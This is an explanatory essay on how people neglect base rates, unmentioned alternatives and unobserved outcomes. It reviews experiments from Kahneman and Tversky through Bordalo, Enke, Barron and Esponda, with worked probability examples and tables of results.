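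The cluster of answers at 25% shows how large the change is. A person who answers 25% has relied on the base rate and ignored the ball, the opposite of what the representativeness heuristic implies. Gigerenzer had objected to using one heuristic to explain why people neglect base rates and another to explain why they rely on them too much. The feature model explains both errors in the same way and predicts which changes in the numbers or wording will turn one into the other.

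In the earlier models, diagnosticity determined which scenarios or members of a group came to mind. In the newer model, a related idea, contrast, affects which features people pay attention to. A feature has high contrast if it is much more probable under one hypothesis than under the other. Contrast applies to all the features that people could use, including the base rate, so an extreme base rate can draw attention away from the evidence, just as strong evidence can draw attention away from the base rate.

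This complicates the question of whether representativeness makes people forget the alternative hypothesis. Someone who answers 80% to the green ball problem may have compared the contents of both urns, or may never have thought about urn B. The answer is the same either way because urn B is the mirror image of urn A, so Bordalo and colleagues also ran a version whose question doesn't mention urn B.

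The main weakness of the feature model is that it has a formula for contrast but none for prominence. Researchers have to judge which wording will make a feature stand out, then check with experiments. They also have to decide which features to include. The share of heads and the match were easy to choose because Kahneman and Tversky's work pointed to them, but researchers may have no earlier work to guide them on a new problem.

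### Where does prominence come from?

Bordalo, Gennaioli and colleagues (2026) propose in *A Cognitive Theory of Reasoning and Choice* that a feature is prominent because it mattered in similar problems the person solved before. In their model, people first work out what kind of problem they face by comparing it with categories of past problems. Each category brings a habit of attending to certain features.

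The main example is a jar of jam. A shopper who sees it on a supermarket shelf treats it as something to buy and looks at the price. If the same jam comes in a fancy jar on a wooden tasting board, the shopper may treat it as something to enjoy and think about the taste. The shopper may then be willing to pay more, even though the jam and the shopper's tastes are the same.

In the basic version of the model, people choose the category with the highest score:

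score = familiarity × similarity + a random amount

Familiarity depends on how often and how recently a person has used the category, and similarity depends on how well the current problem fits it. People can also raise the similarity by ignoring circumstances that don't fit, which lets them apply a familiar category to problems where it does not belong.

Bordalo and colleagues use two categories to explain the gambler's fallacy. In *frequency estimation*, a person knows how a process works and judges a single outcome, such as whether a fair coin will land heads, which draws attention to the individual flip. In *agnostic inference*, a person does not know how the process works and learns about it from several observations, such as judging a restaurant from a few reviews. This draws attention to the share of good reviews, which is what the person should look at.

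A question about HHHHHH and HTHHTT resembles both frequency estimation, because the coin is fair, and inference, because there are many flips. Suppose its similarity is 0.8 to frequency estimation and 0.9 to inference (these numbers are invented). If the two are equally familiar, then, ignoring the random amount, the person treats the question as inference, looks at the share of heads, and commits the fallacy. If frequency estimation is 1.2 times as familiar, its score is 0.8 × 1.2 = 0.96, compared with 0.90 for inference, and the person answers correctly. Longer series resemble frequency estimation less, so they should produce more errors.

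This leads to a prediction that the 2025 model did not make. People who have recently solved many inference problems should be more likely to commit the gambler's fallacy, despite their extra practice with statistics. Experience can also fail to help. Someone who has learned to apply Bayes' rule to problems with stated numbers may not recognise that the Linda problem, which has none, also calls for the rules of probability.

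People who treat the urn problem as inference attend to the green ball and neglect the base rate, while people who treat it as frequency estimation give the base rate, 25%. In the taxicab problem, however, frequency estimation is supposed to make people give the likelihood, 80%, because they answer a frequency question, "How often is the witness right?", instead of the one in the problem. The same category leads to different answers because the two descriptions make different numbers prominent, so the theory still relies partly on prominence, not just past experience.

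The theory also doesn't explain where its categories come from, a question Bordalo and colleagues leave to future research. They use only four categories, two for statistical problems and two for choices such as whether to buy jam. Having so few categories limits what the theory can explain after the fact, but a researcher who could add one for each result that didn't fit would have the freedom that Gigerenzer objected to. The paper contains no new experiments. The most direct test would be to randomly assign people to different kinds of practice problems and then ask them all the same question about coin flips.

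## Why do people overlook explanations that nobody has mentioned?

In the urn and taxicab problems, people can read every hypothesis they need to consider. When a car won't start, the driver has to think of the possible causes. In *Fault Trees* (1978, reprinted 2012), Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein tested how well people notice that a list of causes is incomplete.

A fault tree is a diagram that sorts the ways something can fail into branches. In one experiment, a group saw a tree with seven branches: the battery, the starting system, the ignition system, the fuel system, other engine problems, vandalism, and "all other problems". They imagined 100 cars that would not start and estimated how many belonged on each branch. Another group saw the tree without three of those branches. Cars still have the missing faults, so the second group should have counted cars with those faults under "all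 other problems".

Gennaioli and Shleifer describe an experiment in which people judged why a car would not start. People gave a probability of 0.22 to causes other than the battery, fuel system or engine when those other causes were grouped into a single category, and 0.44 in total when specific ones were listed. Experienced mechanics also gave the single category too low a probability, but their error was smaller than that of people who were not mechanics.

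The two figures break the addition rule, so at least one is wrong. The comparison does not show which, because people could forget causes that a short list omits or overestimate causes that a long list includes.

### Probabilities of descriptions

Amos Tversky and the psychologist Derek Koehler built a theory around results like this one. According to *Support Theory* (Tversky and Koehler, 1994), people attach probabilities to descriptions of events and not to the events themselves. Each description has some amount of *support*, which is how strong the evidence for it seems. The judged probability of A rather than B is then:

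judged P(A rather than B) = support for A / (support for A + support for B)

Spelling out what a description covers, which Tversky and Koehler call *unpacking*, can remind people of possibilities they had forgotten or make the listed ones seem more important. Suppose the three named causes of car failure have a combined support of 7. If "all other problems" has a support of 2, its judged probability is 2/9, or 0.22. If listing specific problems raises that support to 5.5, the judged probability rises to 5.5/12.5, or 0.44. (These support values are invented to match the results.) Unpacking the alternative lowers the judged probability of the hypothesis.

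The formula also implies that the probabilities people give to two competing descriptions always add up to 100%, but the probabilities they give to three or more usually add up to more than that. Suppose three teams each have a support of 3, and people judge each team against "one of the other two". If that vague phrase has a support of 4 instead of 6, each team gets 3/7, or 43%, and the total is 129%.

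People might also think a listed cause, such as the ignition system, is more likely because they assume the experimenter had a reason to mention it. To test this, Tversky and Koehler asked people to take the last digit of their telephone number and estimate what percentage of couples have that many children. A telephone number gives no hint about family size, but the estimates for the different digits still added up to more than 100%.

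### Battery, fuel and ignition

Gennaioli and Shleifer use limited recall to explain why a vague description has too little support, which support theory leaves unexplained. Suppose that a car can fail to start for only three reasons. In this invented example, out of 100 such cars, 50 have a bad battery, 30 have a fuel problem and 20 have an ignition problem. A local thinker who recalls one possibility per hypothesis is asked how likely it is that the cause is something other than the battery. They think of fuel, the most common such cause, so they compare 30 with 50 and answer 30/80, or 37.5%. If the question names both fuel and ignition, they compare 30 + 20 with 50 and give the right answer, 50%.

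Proposition 4 in their 2010 paper generalises this. A person who recalls one scenario per hypothesis gives the listed parts a higher total probability than the whole, provided that the scenario recalled for the whole also fits one of the parts. Any list can meet this condition by ending with "or anything else".

In the car example, representativeness doesn't determine which cause comes to mind. Fuel problems and ignition problems both rule out the battery as the cause with certainty, so they are equally diagnostic of "something other than the battery". In the model, the local thinker therefore thinks of fuel problems, which are more common, and forgets ignition problems only because memory is limited. The hot dog voter, by contrast, forgot the most common kind of qualified candidate because a rarer kind was more distinctive.

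Unpacking does not always raise a probability, which is a problem for both theories. Psychologists later found that students gave a higher probability to "death from a natural cause" than to a version that listed some unlikely natural causes. By Proposition 4, the longer description should have reminded the students of more ways to die. Perhaps they judged the whole category by the listed examples, which displaced likelier causes they would have thought of on their own.

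Craig Fox and Robert Clemen propose a rival explanation, one that does not involve forgetting, in *Subjective probability assessment in decision analysis* (2005). They suggest that people start by giving every listed option the same probability and then adjust too little for what they know. This fits the car experiment well. The full tree had seven branches, so an even split would give a total of four-sevenths, or 0.57, to "all other problems" and the three branches that the short tree left out. The short tree had four branches, so "all other problems" would get 0.25. The actual answers, 0.44 and 0.22, were somewhat below these starting points.

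Other evidence for this explanation comes from questions whose alternatives nobody could forget. In 2003, Fox and Rottenstreich asked how likely it was that Sunday would be hotter than any other day of the next week, which suggests two options. They also asked how likely it was that the hottest day would be Sunday, which suggests seven. Answers leaned towards one-half with the first wording and one-seventh with the second. *Revisiting Partition Priming in judgment under uncertainty*, a replication of that study, supports the effect but shows that it depends more on context than the replicators had expected. Car drivers may well both forget some causes and spread probability too evenly over the rest.

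### Insurance against "any reason"

In 1993 Johnson and colleagues found that people would pay more in total for two flight insurance policies, one covering terrorism and the other mechanical failure, than for a single policy covering a crash for "any reason". People also valued two hospital insurance policies, one for "any disease" and one for "any accident", more highly in total than a single policy for "any reason". In both cases the single policy covers everything the two separate ones do.

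Gennaioli and Shleifer explain this the same way they explain the car experiment. Suppose that out of 1,000 people, six will go to hospital with a disease and four after an accident, at a cost of $10,000 each. Full insurance is worth $100 per person, leaving aside the extra that cautious people will pay for security. A local thinker who hears "any reason" thinks only of disease, compares the six ill people with the 990 who stay out of hospital, and values the policy at about $60. If the policy names both risks, the local thinker values it at $100.

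They also use the model to explain why people pay far too much to insure against narrow risks, such as a broken appliance. A local thinker who considers insuring against disease forgets about accidents, and so overestimates how often the policy will pay. But with these numbers the policy is worth $60.00 and the local thinker would pay $60.24. Forgetting a rare event barely changes what someone would pay to insure against a different one, so most of the overpayment must have another cause. The model is more convincing about why people don't insure against earthquakes until one happens, because people see no value in insuring against a risk that never comes to mind.

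### Testing one hypothesis at a time

People who forget an alternative may also fail to look for evidence about it. A doctor who suspects a disease because of a rash, for example, may never ask how common the rash is among patients without the disease. In 1979 Doherty and colleagues gave the name *pseudodiagnosticity* to the tendency to ask how likely the evidence is if one's own hypothesis is true, but not how likely it is if the alternative is true. People who do this treat the evidence as diagnostic without knowing whether it is more likely under one hypothesis than the other.

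*Selective hypothesis testing* (Sanbonmatsu, Posavac and colleagues, 1998) traces this error and many others to the habit of checking one hypothesis against a standard and accepting it if it is good enough. A basketball fan predicting the next champion might think of the Chicago Bulls, decide that they have the qualities of a champion, and stop without comparing them with any other team. Sanbonmatsu and colleagues count Kahneman and Tversky's 1973 theory as an early version of this idea, because people can judge how much Tom W. resembles a computer scientist without thinking about any other field.

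Judging one explanation without considering others often works. Someone who knows what champions are usually like can judge a team fairly well without reviewing the whole league. This approach fails when the evidence fits other explanations equally well. Suppose a shop owner wonders whether the manager is to blame for falling profits. The owner may find some poor decisions and blame the manager, even though a weak economy would have reduced profits anyway. An owner who asks why profits fell has more reason to think of the economy.

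### Do people fail to look, or fail to calculate?

In experiments like those of Doherty and colleagues, participants received numerical probabilities and also had to take base rates into account. Some may have ignored the alternative because they did not know how to combine so many numbers. Hayes, Hawkins and Newell (2015), in *Why do people fail to consider alternative hypotheses in judgments under uncertainty?*, removed the arithmetic. They asked 900 people to imagine being a doctor whose patient had a red rash on the fingers and might have a fictional disease, Buragamo. Participants only had to select whichever of four pieces of information were necessary for the diagnosis: how common Buragamo was, how common the alternative was, how often people with Buragamo had the rash, and how often people with the alternative had it. They never saw any numbers.

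For one group, the alternative was just not having Buragamo. A second group also read that several diseases could cause the rash. A third read that a specific disease, Terragaxis, could cause it. The last row of the table gives the total for selections that contained everything Bayes' rule requires.

| Information selected | No other disease mentioned | "A number of diseases" | Terragaxis named |
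|---|---|---|---|
| Only how often Buragamo causes the rash | 34.4% | 37.0% | 19.4% |
| Only the two rash rates | 22.7% | 25.7% | 50.7% |
| Anything about the alternative | 41.1% | 41.9% | 70.5% |
| Both rash rates and at least one base rate | 8.4% | 3.6% | 7.4% |

Most people in the first two groups selected no information about the alternative, although doing so would have taken one more click. Telling people that other diseases existed made almost no difference, but naming one made a large difference. This resembles the car experiment, in which the phrase "all other problems" brought too little to mind until the tree listed those problems.

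Naming Terragaxis did not lead people to the right method, however. It led them to compare the two rash rates, and fewer of them then asked how common Buragamo was. The share who selected everything they needed stayed below 10% in all three groups. (The instruction to select only what was necessary may have kept that share down.)

In a second experiment, Hayes and colleagues told 948 people that 80% of earlier patients had Buragamo, and asked them to estimate the probability that a new patient had it. Participants then learned that the patient had a rash, and how common the rash was among people with and without the disease.

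| Rash rate with Buragamo | Rash rate without it | Correct new probability | Average change in estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 80% | None |
| 90% | 10% | 97% | Up |
| 10% | 90% | 31% | Down |
| 10% | 10% | 80% | Down |

The first three averages moved in the right direction, but generally by less than Bayes' rule requires. Hayes and colleagues conclude that people mostly go wrong when they form their picture of the problem. They do not see that the alternative matters, but can use information about it once they have it.

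The last row of the table counts against this, because people lowered their estimates even though a rash that is equally rare with and without the disease carries no information. They seem to have noticed that few Buragamo patients have a rash but given too little weight to how few other patients do. The 90/90 group is a weaker test of whether people used both rates, because someone who looked only at the 90% for Buragamo would also have had little reason to move far from 80%.

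In other problems, people often answer incorrectly even when they have all the numbers. In one experiment that Hayes and colleagues describe, participants judged the probability that a woman with a positive mammogram had cancer. They knew the base rate of cancer and the test's rates of detection and false alarms, but fewer than 15% gave the correct answer unless they also received more information about the false alarms. So although failing to look for an alternative is a large part of the problem, and probably the first part, people also misuse information about the alternative when they have it.

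### A question that leaves out urn B

Most wrong answers to the green ball problem, such as 80%, do not show whether a person forgot urn B, but Bordalo and colleagues found one that does. They asked some participants the standard question, which is how likely it is that the green ball came from urn A as opposed to urn B. They gave others the same problem but asked only for the probability that the ball came from urn A.

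The share of people who answered 20% rose from 7.3% to 19.2%, and a smaller share gave the correct answer of 57%. Since 20% is the probability of "A and green", the people who gave that answer had correctly combined both numbers about urn A.

They left out the comparison with urn B. A person who had also worked out the 0.15 for "B and green" would see that 0.20 and 0.15 do not add up to 1, and that urn A is more probable than urn B. Answering 20% implies that urn B has a probability of 80%, although green balls are rare in urn B.

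Neither the representativeness heuristic nor the 2010 model of local thinking can explain this answer. In the feature model, a hypothesis can itself be more or less prominent, and a person who does not attend to urn B never makes the comparison.

The result also complicates the link between neglecting the alternative and confirmation bias, because neglect can make people underrate a hypothesis as well as overrate it. Bordalo and colleagues cite the psychologist Raymond Nickerson's proposal that people often read evidence as too favourable to a hypothesis because they neglect the alternative. That describes someone who thinks only about the colour of the balls in urn A and answers 80%. But someone who also remembers the base rate of urn A answers 20%, which is lower than the base rate itself. The correct answer is 57%, so using more of the relevant information makes the error larger, from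 23 percentage points too high to 37 points too low.

Participants could have answered 20% by copying a figure from the problem, since urn A is 20% blue and urn B is 20% green. This may account for some of the 7.3% who gave that answer in the standard version, but it does not easily explain why the share more than doubled when only the question changed. Participants' own explanations also changed as expected: 49.2% mentioned that the ball could have come from urn B in the standard version, compared with 39.6% when the question left out that possibility. Repeating the experiment with numbers whose product matched no other figure in the problem would settle whether copying affected the results.

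### Do counts restore good reasoning?

In 1995 Gerd Gigerenzer and the psychologist Ulrich Hoffrage argued that people reason much better about such problems when the information comes as *natural frequencies*, or counts of cases. In the green ball problem, these are the numbers of green and blue draws from each urn. The counts already reflect the base rates, so a person only has to compare the 20 green draws from urn A with the 15 from urn B. Gigerenzer and Hoffrage took this improvement as evidence that human intuition suits its natural environment, where people meet cases one by one and never see a base rate or a likelihood.

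Bordalo and colleagues confirmed that many more people came close to the correct answer when the question gave frequencies and mentioned both urns than in the standard problem. In their model, this happens because the selection of the urn and the colour of the ball are no longer separate features with separate numbers, so people have less opportunity to use one and ignore the other. Some people still answered with the base rate or the likelihood.

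The researchers then kept the frequencies but left urn B out of the question. The most common answer was now 20%. Many participants did not use the 15 green draws from urn B, even though they were available as a simple count. Similarly, in the Linda problem, counts removed most of the error when people judged both groups of women side by side, but not when they saw only one group.

Gigerenzer and Hoffrage can still claim that counts help with base rates. The count of 20 already reflects how rarely the computer selects urn A, so a person who answers 20% has not ignored the base rate. They could also object to the wording. A participant who reads "the probability that the ball is from urn A" next to a set of frequencies may take it to mean the share of all draws that are green and from urn A, which is 20%. Asking how many of the green draws came from urn A would remove this ambiguity, but it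 would also direct attention to all the green draws, including those from urn B. Bordalo and colleagues could reasonably answer that this supports their point, since the help would come from showing people the right comparison and not from the counts themselves.

Their experiment rules out the idea that presenting information as counts is enough. It is weaker evidence about intuition in natural settings, because participants read a summary of the draws instead of watching them. Someone who watched all 100 draws would have seen 15 green balls come out of urn B, and might find them harder to overlook than a number in a paragraph.

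## Why do people ignore outcomes they did not observe?

Outside the laboratory, people rarely see all the draws. Newspapers report terrorist attacks and sharp falls in share prices, but not the days without them. Social networks often leave out stories that a reader would disagree with. In *What You See Is All There Is*, Enke (2020) tested whether people allow for missing information when they know exactly which rule decides what they see.

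### Averaging the numbers on the screen

In each task of Enke's experiment, a computer drew six numbers at random from 50, 70, 90, 110, 130 and 150, with repeats allowed. Participants estimated the average of the six and earned more for accurate answers. They first saw one of the numbers and guessed whether the average was above or below 100. Nearly all guessed the side of 100 that their number was on, as the instructions recommended.

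The computer then showed participants more of the numbers. If they had guessed "above 100", it showed every remaining number above 100, and added lower ones only when fewer than three high ones remained. If they had guessed "below 100", it did the reverse. Participants knew this rule and had to answer questions about it correctly before they could start.

In one task, some people saw 150, guessed high, and then saw 110, 150 and 110. Two other numbers were missing. Both had to be below 100, because the computer would have shown any higher ones, so each was 70 on average. The best estimate was (150 + 110 + 150 + 110 + 70 + 70) / 6 = 110. Someone who forgot the missing numbers and averaged the other four would answer 130.

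The average answer was 119. A control group had the same information, but the computer displayed a 70 in place of each hidden low number and a 130 in place of each hidden high one. Their average answer was 110. The control group could evidently do the arithmetic, so the other group erred because the screen showed nothing in place of the hidden numbers.

Enke scored each answer on a scale where 0 is the correct estimate and 1 is the average of the visible numbers. The 74 people with hidden numbers scored 0.49 on average, but few consistently gave answers halfway between the two. Across this version and two similar ones, 51 of the 224 participants (23%) mostly averaged the visible numbers. Among the 53% of participants who used a recognisable method in at least three tasks, 87% either gave the correct answer or averaged the visible numbers. As with the green ball, people tended to use a piece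 of information fully or not at all. The remaining participants had no stable method, but their answers also leaned towards the visible numbers.

### Do the missing numbers come to mind?

People may ignore the hidden numbers because they never think of them, or because they don't know how to account for them. Most of Enke's participants had the necessary knowledge. When he asked what a set of numbers would average if all of them were above 100, or all below, almost 80% answered correctly.

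Another version removed the selection problem. The computer drew eight numbers, showed four of them at random and hid the rest. The best guess for each hidden number was now 100, the average of all the possible numbers. If the four visible numbers averaged 120, the best estimate of the average of all eight would be 110. People who remembered the hidden numbers but did not understand selection should have done well in this version. But the answers followed much the same pattern as before, and many people again reported the average of the numbers they saw.

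Enke concludes that people often do not think of the hidden numbers. The 1972 theory of representativeness could also explain this result. People who expect even a small sample to resemble its source might think about the four hidden numbers, assume they look like the four visible ones, and so answer 120. That explanation does not work for the original version, where participants knew the hidden numbers were on the other side of 100.

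Enke also varied how hard the arithmetic was. In a simple version, every number was either 70 or 130. In a complex version, half of the possible draws were 70s and the others were six different numbers between 104 and 150. After a guess of "above 100", every hidden number was a 70 in both versions, so the hidden numbers were equally easy to account for. But the visible numbers were harder to average in the complex version, where people might see 150, 104, 148 and 114 instead of four 130s.

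Neglect averaged 0.13 in the simple version and was 0.25 to 0.29 higher in the complex one, depending on the analysis. It also fell when people in the complex version had to estimate the average of two numbers instead of six. Enke attributes this to people having less attention for what is missing when they are busy calculating. The missing 70s may also have been easier to notice when there were only two possible numbers. A one-line reminder about the hidden numbers also reduced neglect, which suggests that people did not already have them in mind.

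This is good evidence that limited attention causes the neglect, but it is not evidence that representativeness does, because none of Enke's ten treatments changed how representative the hidden numbers were. A direct test would hide the same numbers from everyone and vary only how distinctive they were, much as the experiment with blue words did for images people had seen.

### Learning from other people's choices

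Other people's decisions often determine which outcomes we can observe. Only parents can report how happy they are with children, and investors can study returns only from projects that someone funded. *Everyday econometricians* (Barron, Huck and Jehiel, 2023) uses an investment game to study this problem.

Each project in the game consists of three ten-sided dice and succeeds if they add up to 22 or more. Investing costs €1, and a successful project pays €3.40. An investor sees one of the three dice before deciding whether to invest. Other investors who consider the same project see a different one.

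Suppose the investor's die shows an 8. The other two dice must then add up to at least 14, which has a probability of 28%. The average payment is 0.28 × €3.40, or about €0.95, so investing loses money on average. Investing is worthwhile only with a 9 or a 10.

But the investor can also look up past projects that other people chose to fund. If those people invested only when their own die showed at least a 6, 50% of the funded projects with an 8 on the investor's die will have succeeded. At that rate, an 8 seems to be worth €1.70. The record is misleading because it leaves out the projects that looked bad to other people, which would have failed more often. In a model that Jehiel published in 2018, people who take such a record at face value end up investing whenever they see a 6 or higher, so they invest half of the time instead of a fifth of the time.

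Barron and colleagues tested this with 192 people in Berlin. All of them knew how the dice determined success, so they could have ignored the record. The table shows how often they chose to invest in the last five of 20 rounds.

| Record of other people's projects | Invested |
|---|---|
| All projects, including those that others turned down | 28% |
| Funded projects only | 36% |
| Funded projects only, with a computer that funds only winners as one of the other investors | 42% |
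| Funded projects only, with everyone seeing the same die | 29% |

When one investor made better decisions, the record became more misleading for the rest, as the model predicts. The model also predicts the result in the last row. When everyone sees the same die, the funded projects with a 9 are a fair sample of all projects with a 9, so the record doesn't mislead anyone. People invested more than a fifth of the time even when they saw every project, so something else, perhaps a taste for investing, also raised the figures.

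An online experiment compared people's choices in the game with their choices in two lotteries that stated the probability of success. One lottery used the correct probabilities, and the other used the success rates from the record of funded projects. Of 202 people, 54% invested exactly as often in the game as in the lottery with the recorded rates, and 83% invested more often in the game than in the lottery with the correct probabilities.

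Part of this overinvestment has another cause, because people in this game also invested too much when they had no record to consult. Barron and colleagues therefore ran a version in which a total of 17 was enough for success. People without a record came closer to the correct choices, but 53% of those with a record still invested exactly as often as they did with the record's success rates.

Ignoring unobserved outcomes can look like overconfidence. Entrepreneurs may be too optimistic because they have studied only businesses that somebody thought worth starting, not because they overrate themselves.

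As in Enke's experiment, people did better when the problem was simpler, here with two dice instead of three. But leading questions meant to expose the mistake did not help with three dice. People who think of the missing projects may still make the mistake when it is hard to work out how those projects would have turned out.

### Does it help to know the rule?

López-Pérez, Pintér and Sánchez-Mangas (2022), in *Some conditions (not) affecting selection neglect*, varied how much people knew about the filter. Each of 186 students had an urn of 100 balls, which was equally likely to contain 10, 40 or 60 red balls, with the rest blue. In each of ten rounds, the computer drew five balls, putting each one back before drawing the next. It showed the student every red ball but had only a 10% chance of showing each blue one. The student then guessed how many red balls were in the urn.

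This filter makes an urn look redder than it is. If 10 of the 100 balls are red, about half of the balls the student sees will be red. If 60 are red, about 94% of the balls the student sees will be.

A third of all guesses should have been "60". Students who knew the exact rule gave this answer 31.3% of the time, compared with 53.1% for students who knew only that the computer did not show every draw and 56.6% for those who knew nothing about hidden draws. Knowing the exact rule therefore seems to have prevented the error, while the vague warning made little difference. The warning did not make students less confident either. Confidence rose over the ten rounds, even though many students saw almost only red balls and knew that no urn was more than 60% red.

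Participants in Enke's experiment also knew the rule, but many of them still neglected the hidden numbers. The results probably differ because the correction was easier in the experiment with the balls. Someone who knows that the computer draws five balls and shows all the red ones can infer from two red balls that the other three were blue.

López-Pérez and colleagues think people may notice the hidden draws. Without knowing the rule that determines which draws are hidden, people cannot tell how to correct for it, so they may simplify the problem by treating the visible balls as a random sample. Students who did best on a test of reflective thinking followed this approach more consistently, so carelessness is an unlikely explanation. The approach is a fairly reasonable default when the rule is unknown, but it does not justify growing confidence.

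Experts can ignore how their data were filtered even when they know how the filter works. *Mislearning from Selected Crime Data*, a preliminary draft by González, De Martini and colleagues (2026), reports an experiment with 182 Colombian police captains who had served for 14 years on average. The captains saw the number of reported crimes in each of two fictitious neighbourhoods, along with the share of crimes that people report in each. They then judged which neighbourhood had more crime.

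Suppose one neighbourhood has 30 crime reports and a reporting rate of 19%, and another has 60 reports and a rate of 40%. The first had about 158 crimes (30/0.19) and the second had 150 (60/0.40), even though the second has twice as many reports. The captains correctly identified the neighbourhood with more crime 41% of the time when it had fewer reports, as in this example, and 77% of the time when it had more reports.

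The captains had a calculator and could see the reporting rates on the screen, so difficult arithmetic and missing information explain little of this. Making the rates more prominent did not help. When captains could choose only one figure to see besides the number of reports, 36% picked something other than the reporting rates, such as average age or unemployment. Those who considered crime reports reliable made more of these errors. González and colleagues conclude that many captains misunderstood how reports relate to crime, which is a different problem from failing to notice the rates. This experiment varied the reporting rates and their prominence but, like Enke's, did not vary representativeness.

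### Four kinds of case

To judge whether something causes an outcome, people have to compare cases with and without it, which the flight instructors did not do with praise. In an invented example, 100 people have a cold and 80 of them take a remedy.

| | Better within a week | Not better within a week | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Took the remedy | 64 | 16 | 80 |
| Did not take it | 16 | 4 | 20 |

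Most of the 100 people took the remedy and got better. But 80% of those who took it recovered within a week (64 of 80), and so did 80% of those who did not (16 of 20). If the two groups were equally ill to begin with, the remedy had no effect. The usual measure of an effect is the difference between these two rates:

effect = P(outcome given cause) − P(outcome given no cause) = 0.80 − 0.80 = 0

The 64 recoveries are little evidence that the remedy works without the bottom row, which covers the 20 people who went without it. If only four of those 20 had recovered, the difference in recovery rates would be 0.80 − 0.20 = 0.60, and the same 64 recoveries would be part of a strong case for the remedy.

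Of the four kinds of case, those in which both the cause and the effect are present influence people's judgements most, and those in which both are absent influence them least. The psychologists Craig McKenzie and Laurie Mikkelsen, in *A Bayesian View of Covariation Assessment* (2007), call this one of the two most robust findings in the field. In the example, a person who judges this way will be impressed by the 64 people who took the remedy and recovered, and will hardly notice the four who neither took it nor recovered.

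Representativeness seems to explain well why people ignore outcomes they did not observe. Someone who takes a remedy and gets better fits our picture of a remedy that works, while someone who takes nothing and stays ill does not bring remedies to mind. But McKenzie and Mikkelsen argue that giving the first case more weight can be correct, because causes and effects are usually rare.

Suppose that 10% of people eat a certain food and 10% have a rash. If the two are unrelated, 1% of people will have both and 81% will have neither. If they are related, the figures might instead be 5.5% and 85.5%. A randomly chosen person is then 5.5 times as likely to have both if the two are related (5.5/1), but only about 1.06 times as likely to have neither (85.5/81). By Bayes' rule, one person with both is much stronger evidence of a relationship than one person with neither.

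If the food and the rash were both very common, a person with neither would be stronger evidence than a person with both. McKenzie and Mikkelsen found that when it was clear that absence was rare, people did treat cases with both things absent as more informative than cases with both present. The usual weights therefore seem to be partly a sensible response to rarity. They would still mislead people about the cold remedy, because most people took it and most people recovered.

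This result does not rule out representativeness in the diagnostic sense. The factor of 5.5 measures diagnosticity, so people who focus on the most diagnostic cases will favour the same cases as people who follow Bayes' rule. Those who focus on the most diagnostic cases go wrong only if they ignore the rest. Among 1,000 people in the example, if the food and the rash are related, 55 will have both and 855 will have neither. Each of the 855 is very weak evidence, but together they provide about half as much evidence as the 55, measured in doublings of the odds. To separate the two explanations, an experiment would have to measure whether people ignore these weaker cases or give them the correct small weight.

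### Judging a policy without knowing the alternative

When a government introduces a policy, nobody sees what would have happened in the same place without it. Amemiya, Heyman and Walker (2024), in *Calculated Comparisons*, studied how people reason about this unseen outcome. They told 240 Americans about a new virus in five regions. Hawaii introduced a policy on the fifth day, and its cases immediately began to fall. The other four regions did nothing. Cases kept rising in two of them and fell in the other two.

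In one version, cases kept rising in Oregon and California and fell on two islands, Hokkaido in Japan and Te Waipounamu in New Zealand. Some participants read that scientists expected the virus to follow a similar path throughout the United States. Others read the same about islands. Everyone saw the same graph of all five regions. (For other participants, the islands and the American states swapped places.)

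The table shows how likely participants thought it was that the policy had caused the fall, on a scale from 0 to 100.

| | Cases rose in the emphasised regions | Cases fell in the emphasised regions |
|---|---|---|
| 120 students | 75 | 52 |
| 120 adults recruited online | 75 | 40 |

People who agreed about what had happened in Hawaii could therefore disagree about the policy. Their judgements of it closely matched their beliefs about what would have happened without it. Students who thought Hawaii's cases would have fallen anyway rated the policy 32 on average, while those who thought otherwise rated it 80. Amemiya and colleagues asked about the policy first, so that the question about what would have happened without it could not prompt people to compare the two.

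This mistake differs from the flight instructors'. Only 18% of the students and 16% of the online group explained their answers by what had happened in Hawaii alone, while about half mentioned the regions that the story emphasised. People can use a comparison when they are shown one, but because everyone saw the other four regions, the experiment does not show how many would have thought to look for one themselves.

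Similarity did affect which comparison people used. In a smaller study with 43 students, Amemiya and colleagues did not emphasise any comparison. The students learned that a town in Pennsylvania had evacuated its residents during an insect infestation, and saw what happened in four towns that had delayed evacuating, two in Pennsylvania and two in Southeast Asia. They relied more on the Pennsylvanian towns. Their ratings were 24 points higher when the outcomes in those towns suggested that the evacuation had worked than when the outcomes suggested that it had not.

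This is close to representativeness in the 1972 sense, because people chose the cases that most resembled the one they were judging. The choice was sensible here, since a nearby town probably differs from the evacuated one in fewer ways that matter. Resemblance can therefore help people find a good comparison, though it can also lead them away from one.

People also know how to use comparisons to influence others. Amemiya and colleagues asked another 240 people to imagine being politicians who supported or opposed the Hawaiian policy, and to choose a graph for the evening news. The graph could show Hawaii alone, all five regions, or Hawaii with one of two pairs of other regions. Participants tended to choose the pair that favoured their side. Viewers of such a broadcast would be worse off than Enke's participants, who knew the rule that decided which numbers they saw.

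## Do feedback and prompts bring neglected information back?

A doctor who overrates positive test results will eventually meet many patients who tested positive but are healthy. The doctor had left these cases out, so seeing them might correct the mistake without anyone pointing it out. Esponda, Vespa and Yuksel (2024) tested this in *Mental Models and Learning* by giving people the same problem 200 times.

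### Two hundred rounds

In each round, a computer picked one of 100 imaginary projects, 15 of which were successes. A test of the project gave the right result 80% of the time. Participants estimated the probability of success both if the test was positive and if it was negative. They then saw the test result and whether the project had succeeded. A list of all earlier rounds stayed on the screen. The numbers match those in the taxicab problem, so the correct answer after a positive test is again 41%, and after a negative test it is 4%.

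One group of 64 students knew both statistics from the start, while another 64 could learn them only from the outcomes. In the first round, 56% of the informed group answered 80% and 20%, which ignores the base rate. The informed group's average estimate after a positive test was 64%, compared with 60% in the uninformed group, whose members were guessing. The table shows the averages after 200 rounds for these two groups and three others.

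| Group | Final estimate after a positive test (correct: 41%) |
|---|---|
| Knew the statistics | 54% |
| Did not know the statistics | 46% |
| Knew the statistics, and heard after round 1 if they were wrong | 43% |
| Knew the statistics, and saw a running summary | 44% |
| Did not know the statistics, and saw a running summary | 41% |

The informed group could have worked out the answer before the first round, but ended up further from it than the uninformed group. The difference came from the informed participants who began with 80% and 20%. The rest finished about as close to the correct answers as the uninformed group.

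Telling people that their answer was wrong removed most of the error, even though the message did not mention the base rate or give the right answer. People who had started with 80% and 20% now finished at 45% on average. They could have learned from the outcomes all along, but seem not to have thought they needed to.

In another version, participants could lock in their answers at any point but could not leave early. Only half of those who knew the statistics chose to see more than 20 rounds, compared with 94% of those who did not. Locking in early was not always a mistake, since informed people who had avoided the 80% answer locked in just as early, and some of them probably needed fewer rounds.

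The running summary counted the successes and failures after each test result and gave the share of positive tests that had been successes, so nobody had to tally a long list. Both groups came close to the correct answer.

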